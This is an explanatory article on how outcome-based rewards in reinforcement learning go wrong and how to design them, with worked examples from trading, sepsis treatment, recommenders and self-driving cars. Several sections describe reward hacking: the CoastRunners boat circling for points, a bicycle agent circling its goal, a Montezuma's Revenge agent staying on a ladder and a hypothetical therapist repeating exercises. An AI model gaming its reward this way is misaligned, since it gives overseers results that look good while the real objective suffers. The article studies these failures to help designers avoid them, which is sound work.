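# Outcome-based rewards in reinforcement learning: how they go wrong and how to design them

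## What a reward is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. Researchers have used the method to train Go-playing programs, control robots and improve the mathematical reasoning of language models.

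Many rewards are outcome-based, meaning they depend on what happened after the agent decided, such as whether a trade made money or a patient survived. A process-based reward depends on how the agent reached its decision, such as whether each step of an argument holds up. Designers like outcome-based rewards because nobody has to know beforehand what a good decision looks like. But an outcome depends on chance as well as on the decision, and it is seldom exactly what the designer cares about. The true objective is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the measurable quantity that stands in for it during training. Any mismatch between the two is reward misspecification, whether or not an agent exploits it. Reward hacking is the narrower case in which the agent raises the proxy reward while the true objective stagnates or falls.

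### The basic terms

Suppose an agent trades a single share. Each morning it faces a state, which includes recent prices, its cash and whether it already owns the share. It then chooses an action, either holding the share for the day or staying in cash. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. A policy can be deterministic or random ("in this state, hold with probability 0.7"). In the evening the agent receives its reward, the day's profit in dollars.

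A run of such days is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted. Suppose an episode lasts three days, the profits are 2, −1 and 3 dollars, and each day's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The return is then 2 − 0.9 + 2.43 = 3.53. (Finance uses the same word for the gain on an investment; "market return" and "portfolio return" keep that meaning apart.)

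OpenAI's *Part 1*, the chapter on key concepts in its introductory course, adds two points that are important for trading. A state is a complete description of the world, but an agent often has only a partial description, called an observation. A trader, for example, cannot see other people's orders. The environment changes in response to the agent's actions, but it may also change on its own. A market-wide price move that would have happened whatever the agent did is exogenous noise.

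Because of such noise, one policy can produce a return of 3.53 in one episode and −10 in the next. Standard reinforcement learning therefore looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $R(\tau)$ its return, and the average runs over every episode the policy could produce, weighted by probability. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the control problem in the same terms. The spread of returns plays no part in this objective. A policy that earns 10 dollars for certain ties with one that gains 1,010 or loses 990 on the toss of a coin. Nor does the agent ever observe an expected return. It sees individual returns and has to learn from those.

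### How a return changes a policy

Many current systems learn by policy gradients. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, and $G_t$ for the rewards collected from that step on. The direction in which to move the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t-b(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely in that state. It is multiplied by the term in brackets, which is the return minus a reference value $b$, called the baseline. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, and a larger difference produces a larger step. The return excludes rewards from before the action. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation, explains that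 these rewards have no bearing on how good the action was and would only add noise.

The baseline can be any function of the state that does not depend on the action. Subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. Because action probabilities sum to one, a constant added to every return pushes all actions up together, and those pushes cancel on average. Subtracting the baseline does change the noise in the estimate. If returns range from 990 to 1,010 and there is no baseline, every action the agent tries gets a large upward push, and the small differences between actions take many samples to detect. With a baseline of 1,000, the pushes range from −10 to 10. The usual baseline is the average return from that state under the current policy. An action's advantage is its expected gain over that average, though practitioners also use the term for estimates of this gain from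 a single return.

Estimating that average normally takes another neural network, and for language models the extra network is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid the expense. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, a scorer gives each a reward $r_i$, and the group itself supplies the baseline:

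$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to learning, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation because, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that division biases learning towards questions on which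 nearly all answers earn the same reward.

When the reward is outcome-based, every token (word or word fragment) in an answer receives the same advantage, so a false start inside a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest of it. The reward for the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* checked only the final answer and the format, with no constraint on the reasoning, yet the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Mathematics is a favourable case because the answer key stays fixed, whereas a share price changes from day to day. Even in mathematics, a lucky guess can match the key.

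### Good decisions with bad outcomes

An outcome $Y$ is a function of the state, the action and chance:

$$Y=f(s,a,\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything that nobody could know at the time of the decision. Decision quality is the expected value of the decision, by the designer's true objective, given what could be known when the agent took it. If the true objective is simply the outcome, say money won, then decision quality is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]$, and luck is the remainder, $Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]$. For any given decision luck averages zero, by construction. In a single case it can be far larger than the quality of the decision.

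These three bets, with amounts in dollars, show how far apart the two can be.

| Bet | Terms | Expected profit | Chance of any profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%: win 100; 40%: lose 100 | +20 | 60% |
| B | 10%: win 500; 90%: lose 100 | −40 | 10% |
| C | 90%: win 10; 10%: lose 200 | −11 | 90% |

Taking bet A is a good decision, worth +20, even when bad luck of −120 makes it lose, while taking bet B is a bad decision, worth −40, even when good luck of +540 makes it win. An agent that tried each bet once and got these results would become more likely to take B and less likely to take A. This would happen even with the learning rule working correctly, because the rule uses the return it gets, and here the return was mostly luck.

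Luck in this sense depends on the information available. The result of a horse race is largely luck to a bettor who knows only the odds, but less so to one who could have noticed that the favourite was lame. An assessment of decision quality therefore has to state when the decision was made and what the agent could have known by then, so that it isn't biased by hindsight.

People make the same mistake when they judge each other. In five studies, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) had students read about medical decisions and monetary gambles and how each turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, yet they let them count anyway.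 This outcome bias matters for reward design because a human who scores an agent's decisions after seeing the results is likely to let luck affect the score again.

### Three faults

Luck is only one way a reward can go wrong. Different faults need different remedies, so it helps to know which one is present.

The designer may have measured the wrong quantity. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. A trading agent rewarded for profit before transaction costs has the same problem, since it can increase its reward by trading more while its owner loses money. More data does not help, because it makes the agent better at the wrong task.

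The designer may also have measured the right quantity with noise. Profit after costs may be exactly what the owner wants, but a market-wide move can outweigh the effect of the agent's choice on a single day's profit. If the noise averages zero whatever the agent does, it doesn't change any policy's expected return, so the best policy stays the best. However, differences between policies take longer to show, and an agent whose training stops early may have learned from luck. If the average error depends on the agent's action, the designer is again measuring the wrong quantity. For example, a hospital that records deaths only until discharge can improve its figures by sending sick patients home early.

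The remaining fault is to transform the right quantity before averaging it. Suppose that a designer who wants money pays the agent 1 for any profit and 0 for any loss. The average reward is now the chance of a profit, and bet C, which loses 11 dollars on average, beats bet A by 90% to 60%. The records can be perfect and the data unlimited, and the agent will still settle on C. The trouble comes from the order of operations. Reinforcement learning averages whatever reward it receives, and the average of a transformed outcome is generally not the transformed average. For a single bet, multiplying every profit by the same positive number or adding a constant does no harm, but bending the scale can. (If the designer really does want a high share of winning bets, C is the right choice and there is no fault.)

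### When a proxy is hackable

The definition that Skalse and colleagues propose makes the idea of an exploitable reward exact. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the proxy and $J_2$ the expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

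In words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no two policies like this exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is truly worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 but is truly worth 2. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the worse policy higher. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot must follow a fixed plan, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally can also be hackable. It is safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen's value rises to 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two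 rooms together.

Bets A and C also fit the definition, because switching from A to C raises the chance of a profit but lowers the expected profit. Noise that averages zero does not fit, because the definition compares expected returns, which such noise does not change. A reward can therefore be unhackable under this definition and still teach an agent to favor actions that were merely lucky in a short training run.

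By the main theorem, if the set contains all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value, and so provide no training signal, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, the proxy that rewards the cleaning robot for the attic and bedroom was safe for fixed plans, but it is hackable once the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on 60% of days, and nothing on the others, earns 1.2 on both, so the proxy again ranks the worse policy higher. In general, a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Random policies allow small adjustments to those weights, and unless the two rewards agree on every ranking, some adjustment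 raises one sum and lowers the other.

The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But for a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an informative unhackable proxy with a different ranking from the true reward exists whenever the policies differ in their occupancy measures. This helps a designer little, because checking whether a proxy is unhackable requires the true ranking that the proxy was supposed to replace. In practice, searching for an unhackable proxy is the wrong approach. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises, and validating the trained policy before deployment.

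The theorem does not show that hacking is likely in practice, because the definition is very strict. It counts a trivial loss the same as a ruinous one, and it counts reversals that training would hardly ever reach. In the paper's example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, however low its proxy reward for doing so. A rival definition instead concerns whether a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour fails when it is optimised. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". This is consistent with the experiments they cite by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in 2022, in which hacking appeared in five of nine settings, all with proxy rewards that the experimenters had built by hand.

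## Choosing which outcome to reward

A designer has to decide which outcome to reward and how long after the agent's decision to measure it. For a hospital patient, the outcome could be blood pressure an hour after a dose or survival three months later. Survival is closer to the true objective, but it can be measured only once per patient, and much else happens to the patient in the meantime. Blood pressure can be measured all day and responds quickly to the dose, but an agent can raise it without making anyone more likely to survive. The same choice arises in trading, where a purchase can be judged after a minute or after a year.

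A rough calculation shows how many more patients are needed when the outcome is noisy. Suppose that 77.5% of patients survive on one treatment and 79.5% on another. About 3,400 patients have to receive each treatment before the expected gap is twice its standard error (the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone). If the better treatment also raises blood pressure by 5 mmHg, and blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, 72 patients per treatment give the same precision. The early measure therefore needs about a fiftieth as many patients, but this is no use if the rise in blood pressure isn't what keeps them alive.

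### Survival after sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Intensive care doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but nobody knows exactly how much fluid or vasopressor a given patient needs. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained on hospital records to recommend doses of both. The records came from 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For each four-hour block of a patient's stay, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses. A treatment's return could range from −100 to +100, and the system was trained to find the treatments with the highest expected survival after 90 days.

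An average stay lasted about 14 blocks, so the records held roughly a quarter of a million dosing decisions but only 17,083 outcomes. A patient's death lowered the estimated value of the doses before it, including the right ones. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which examines how clinicians respond to such recommendations, accepts that treatment decisions matter a great deal on average but calls their influence on individual outcomes "largely unknowable". A system rewarded when patients survive can therefore learn only from averages over many similar patients.

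Critics led by Jeter argued in 2019 for more attention to short-term goals, such as avoiding low blood pressure. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets. They added that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. Doctors often give extra fluid to raise blood pressure or urine output, and too much fluid may damage organs later. This is a good reason not to base the whole reward on blood pressure, but a weaker reason to leave it out. Jeter's group also suggested much faster feedback, with doses that respond to each fall in pressure, and Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour blocks are coarse.

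Critics also questioned how anyone could tell that the learned policy was better. In their own model, built on 5,366 patients, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors usually scored above the doctors. The scoring method estimates a policy's value from the patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Patients who received neither treatment were mostly the healthiest, so their survival is weak evidence for withholding treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that their system recommends higher vasopressor doses than the doctors gave on average, so it cannot have gained from the same bias. That rules out the simplest version of the problem, but the doctors and the system could still have agreed more often on patients who were going to recover anyway. Rewarding a distant outcome makes the policy harder to evaluate, because the doctor's doses have to match the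 policy's over a whole stay before the patient's survival counts fully as evidence. Komorowski and colleagues call this kind of evaluation very difficult, and they had tested the system only on past records.

Studies published since 2025 often keep the reward for the distant outcome and add small rewards for early signs of it. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a reward of 50 for survival at 28 days and −50 for death. At each two-hour step, it also subtracts 0.3 for each point the patient's SOFA score rises and adds 0.3 for each point it falls. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. Ignoring discounting, a fall of ten points over a stay adds 3 to the total reward. The difference between survival and death is 100, so a ten-point fall offsets an increase of up to 3 percentage points in the risk of death.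 The same calculation works for any mixed reward, and it expresses arbitrary weights as a trade-off that a doctor can judge.

Other reward functions give intermediate measurements more weight relative to the outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, the agent receives 15 if the patient has no acute kidney injury within three days of surgery and −15 otherwise, and loses 1.75 for every state with low blood pressure. Avoiding one such state adds as much expected reward as lowering the risk of kidney injury by almost 6 percentage points, and 18 such states reduce the reward by more than the injury itself does. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* gives 1 for survival and −1 for death, and caps the rewards for SOFA and blood sugar at 0.10 and 0.05 so that they do not override mortality. But the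 caps apply to each step separately, and a patient's stay contains many steps. A four-point fall in SOFA within one step adds as much expected reward as raising the chance of survival by 5 percentage points.

The discount factor also sets the horizon. The brain-injury study uses 0.99. For a patient who stays a week, the outcome comes 84 decisions after the first one, so at the first decision it counts for only 0.99 to the power of 84, or about 0.43, of its full value. The study nevertheless describes late deaths as nearly as important as early ones.

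*Smart Imitator* infers a reward from clinicians' decisions, because deaths are sparse and intermediate rewards are prone to error. It must first separate good decisions from poor ones. One of its rules for sepsis labels a decision poor if SOFA rises, lactate (a blood marker) is high and rising, and blood pressure is outside the range from 70 to 80. This rule still relies on the early proxies, but uses them to select the data.

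### Clicks, viewing time and satisfaction

A recommendation service can count clicks within seconds and viewing time within minutes. It can ask users the next day whether they were glad they watched, or wait a month to see who is still using the service. Suppose it shows each of three videos to 1,000 people and gets these results (the figures are invented).

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Viewers glad they watched |
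|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational headline | 120 | 240 | 24 |
| Plain tutorial | 60 | 420 | 42 |
| Endless argument | 80 | 960 | 20 |

An agent rewarded for clicks will recommend the headline, one rewarded for viewing time will recommend the argument, and one rewarded for user satisfaction will recommend the tutorial.

Satisfaction is harder to measure because users have to answer a question. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem for passengers in self-driving cars. Because surveys rely on biased self-reports and may be too disruptive to run after every trip, the researchers ask whether later behaviour, such as choosing the same service again, would be a better measure. But if a feed shows 50 items a day, a user's return after 30 days follows 1,500 recommendations, a hundred times as many decisions per outcome as in the sepsis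 data. Retention is also only a proxy for satisfaction, because people go back to things they regret using. A designer could instead find early signals that predict satisfaction or retention and reward the agent for the predicted outcome. This gives quick feedback, but a signal that predicted satisfaction under the old policy may stop predicting it once an agent is trained to raise it.

Early signals can be noisy as well as misleading. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a language model to write social-media posts, with a reward based on likes, replies and reposts on Bluesky. They note that a post may get little engagement because it is bad, because it appeared at the wrong time, or because few people follow its subject. High engagement can come from quality, controversy or manipulation. They subtracted each author's recent average from the engagement on a post, which reduces the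 advantage of a large following but not of controversy.

Krishnan and Evans also could not publish every draft to see how it did, so the reward depends on how closely a draft resembles an old post and how successful that post was. Only the best match counts, so one old post that did well by luck can raise the reward of every draft that resembles it. They report better content but leave a comprehensive evaluation to later work, so it isn't clear that the posts improved in any way beyond engagement.

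### What a driving reward implies about crashes

Most of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the car has either arrived safely or not. Designers often also reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, so that the agent gets feedback earlier. Adding such rewards to the true reward is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues used eight checks to examine the rewards in 19 papers on autonomous driving. They examined 10 of the papers in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors.

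| Check | Sign of trouble | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for results | 13 of 19 papers use shaping; none of the 8 studied closely offers a safety guarantee |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse earns more | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | All 9 |
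| Learnable loophole | Trained agents show bad habits that raise the return | Race cars that stay in the track centre when another line is faster |
| Missing attribute | The reward omits a result that people care about | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same result | A collision penalty and a charge for repairs |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
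| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the time limit | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the top four checks means that the reward is faulty. The other four give warnings.

The preference check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, pays 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a crash after half a kilometre earns 501, while staying parked earns 0. Completing the route earns 1,003, so the agent gains nothing by seeking a crash, but it earns more by setting off than by staying parked, even when a crash is certain.

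Two rewards passed this check, and for these Knox and colleagues worked out how much crashing would still leave driving as good as staying parked. One, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing an intersection. It pays 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and earns 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit earns −1. If $p$ is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

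$$-1=0.8\,p-10.1\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p\approx0.835$. That is about 5 successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes once every 110 metres. The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, allows a crash about every kilometre. According to Knox and colleagues, even this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

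The figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but different assumptions would hardly close a gap that large. The collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 for the intersection reward to meet the drunk teenager's standard of roughly one crash per 2,000 km. Designers have a reason to avoid such large penalties, because an agent that drives badly at first may learn that the safest policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the final reward reflects the risk people would accept.

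Rewarding progress can fail to separate good service from bad. A reward for each metre of progress gives the same expected total to a service that always leaves its passengers halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. Official statistics can also make poor rewards. California requires companies to report how far their cars drive between disengagements, when the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver who intervenes early prevents collisions but makes this figure worse. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every effect of a drive in money, including the risk of death, for which the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. This replaces arbitrary weights with prices that people can dispute openly.

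### Paying for a means as if it were an end

The best-known example of rewarding the wrong outcome comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

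Hitting the targets was supposed to be a means of getting round the course. In chess, the example that Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives, a player protects the queen only because it helps to win. An accurate reward pays 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. The position with a safe queen has a high value, meaning that the player can expect a good result from there, but it has no reward of its own. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a designer confuses the two. Write $r$ for the true reward, $V_*$ for the value of each state under the best policy, and $\hat r$ for the proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, after rescaling by a positive number $c$ and adding a constant $k$,

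$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,\qquad 0<\beta\le1.$$

Their example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the means and a large amount $M$ at the goal. From the common state, an attempt to move to the means succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per step. From the means, the agent can stay or go on to the goal, after which it returns to the common state. Take $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. An agent that always moves on reaches the goal about once every 102 steps and averages a reward of 0.97 per step, the best possible result. Now suppose the proxy reward at the means is $M/20=5$ instead of −1. Staying there gives a proxy reward of 5 per step, while always moving on averages only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result any policy can produce.

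The damage depends on how rarely the agent can reach the goal. With a reward of $M/20$ at the means, staying there is the better choice only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/19. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the worst result follows when $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Designers should therefore be most careful when the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in or revisit states with high value and low reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

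A reward learned from people's preferences can have the same fault. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward to their choices. Someone who prefers the clip in which the agent moves towards the goal is judging where the clip leads, but the program fits the reward as if the preference depended only on the rewards inside the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that, with enough comparisons of single steps, the program can learn the value function and use it as the reward. In experiments with the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns the reward and value functions separately.

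The same pattern could occur in medicine. Marklund and colleagues imagine an automated therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. These short exercises are a step towards a cure, but a cured patient leaves and stops generating reward. The system therefore earns the most reward by repeating the exercises indefinitely.

### Rewarding progress without paying for circles

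The simplest remedy is to pay only for the end result, but then an agent may explore for a very long time before it earns anything. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way of adding guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

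$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

All the terms between the first and last cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it; the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third subtracts it, and so on. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In an endless task with $\gamma<1$ and bounded potentials, the last term shrinks to zero, so the result is the same.

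The agent's actions do not affect where it starts, so the shaping changes every policy's expected return from that start by the same amount and preserves the policies' ranking. The shaping also preserves the best action in any later state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$, and the subtracted term is the same for every action. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the shaped reward is unhackable with respect to the original.

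A naive bonus for progress lacks this cancellation. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal worth 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step closer and nothing for each step away. The agent can earn 1 on every other move forever by stepping back and forth. The designer can instead use potential-based shaping, with $\Phi$ set to minus the distance from the goal. The discounted returns are as follows.

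| Reward | Go straight to the goal | Step forwards and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.80 | 0 |
| Goal plus 1 per step closer | 12.77 | 50.25 |
| Goal plus potential-based shaping | 12.80 | 3.00 |

With the naive bonus, endless pacing has a return almost four times as high as reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping adds exactly 3 to the return of both policies, because stepping back subtracts nearly as much reward as stepping forwards added. Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal and the agent learned to circle the goal without reaching it.

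Potential-based shaping also lets a designer use an estimate of a state's value safely. In the three-state example, rewarding the agent with the value itself at every step gave it a reason to stay at the means. With shaping, the agent receives only the change in value, so staying in one state adds nothing if there is no discounting. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but a poor potential can still send a learning agent in the wrong direction for a long time. Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward, such as favoring a patient's survival at 90 days at the expense of quality of life.

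The mixed medical rewards nearly meet the conditions for this form. The brain-injury reward is based on changes in SOFA, so most of the terms cancel, but it never sets the potential of the final state to zero. The total therefore still includes a reward for the patient's final score, which is why the agent would accept somewhat lower survival to improve that score. The glucocorticoid reward caps the change at each step, which prevents the terms from fully cancelling. If a patient's SOFA score jumps by 8 points in one step, the agent loses only 0.1, and if the score then falls by 4 points in each of the next two steps, the agent gains 0.2. The score is back where it started, but the agent has gained 0.1 overall, before discounting. Such a jump must be rare, and an agent that controls only a steroid dose may be unable to cause one, but a designer can remove the incentive by capping the potential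 instead of the change.

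## When noisy outcomes average out and when they reward luck

Even when a reward measures the right outcome, that outcome depends partly on luck. Whether luck changes what an agent finally learns depends on the kind of noise and on how the learning method uses each result. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble, which gives 50 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, half that of the safe action, but only the gamble can give more than 1.

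### Noise that averages out

If the recorded reward is the true reward $r$ plus noise $\eta$, the expected policy-gradient update for a single decision is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,r\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[\eta\mid s,a]\big].$$

If the noise averages zero for every state and action, the second term vanishes and the expected update is the same as without noise. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove this for episodes of many steps and for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. They assume that each reward's noise is a fresh draw, independent of the states and actions so far. The noise then raises the variance of the update by at most

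$$\frac{\sigma_\eta^2\,H\,W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $K$ the number of independent episodes. $W^2$ measures how strongly a single action can move the parameters. Doubling the number of episodes halves this bound.

The luck in the gamble's outcome also averages to zero, so the expected update is still correct. Suppose the agent picks each action half the time and subtracts its average reward, 0.75, as a baseline. The possible updates to the log-odds of gambling, before multiplying by the learning rate, are as follows.

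| Result | Chance | Change in the log-odds of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action pays 1 | 50% | −0.125 |
| Gamble pays 0 | 49.5% | −0.375 |
| Gamble pays 50 | 0.5% | +24.625 |

The average change is −0.125, so in the long run the agent learns to avoid the gamble. But one win cancels about 99 ordinary updates, and the average change reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 samples.

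Comparing simple averages is just as slow. After 10 tries, there is a 9.6% chance that the gamble's average is higher than the safe action's. More data makes this mistake more likely at first, because a single win is enough to put the gamble ahead for up to 49 tries. The probability is 39% after 49 tries, 7.9% after 100, and about 0.15% after 1,000.

This kind of noise only increases the number of samples needed, so a designer can sensibly use cheap, noisy rewards. Suppose paying two annotators instead of one halves the variance of the noise. Under the bound of Timor and colleagues, ten episodes judged twice are then worth the same as twenty judged once. The twenty episodes also average out more of the randomness in the agent's own behaviour, so they are the better choice if running an episode costs little. More careful judging is worthwhile when it reduces the variance faster than it raises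 the cost.

Noise whose mean depends on the action is a different matter. Suppose the casino adds a voucher to every gamble, the software records it as 0.6, and the agent's owner cannot spend it. The recorded average of the gamble is now 1.1, and the agent learns to gamble. Timor and colleagues split the expected squared error of the update into two parts,

$$\frac{\text{variance of one episode's update}}{K}+\lVert\nabla_\theta B\rVert^2,$$

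where $B$ is the total error that the current policy can expect to collect. More episodes shrink only the first part. If the voucher came with both actions, $B$ would be the same for every policy, its gradient would be zero, and the error would do no harm. In a longer task, an error that depends only on the state can still mislead the agent, because its actions affect which states it reaches.

The argument that noise is harmless also assumes that the learning method uses every outcome in proportion to its size. Many methods select, reweight or clip outcomes before learning from them. Noise that averages to zero can then teach the agent to prefer risky actions.

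### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

Suppose the agent can choose among the safe action and ten separate gambles, all with the same odds as before. It tries each gamble ten times and picks the action with the highest average. The chance that at least one gamble wins is 63%, and any gamble that has won looks better than the safe action. The expected value of the highest of the eleven averages is about 3.75, although no action is worth more than 1.

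This is called maximisation bias. If each estimate $\hat Q(a)$ of an action's value is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(a)\big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(a)\big],$$

because the maximum tends to pick an estimate that luck has raised. Economists know the problem from auctions as the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. A designer who trains fifty trading agents and reports the best past result makes the same mistake, unless the report corrects for the number of trials.

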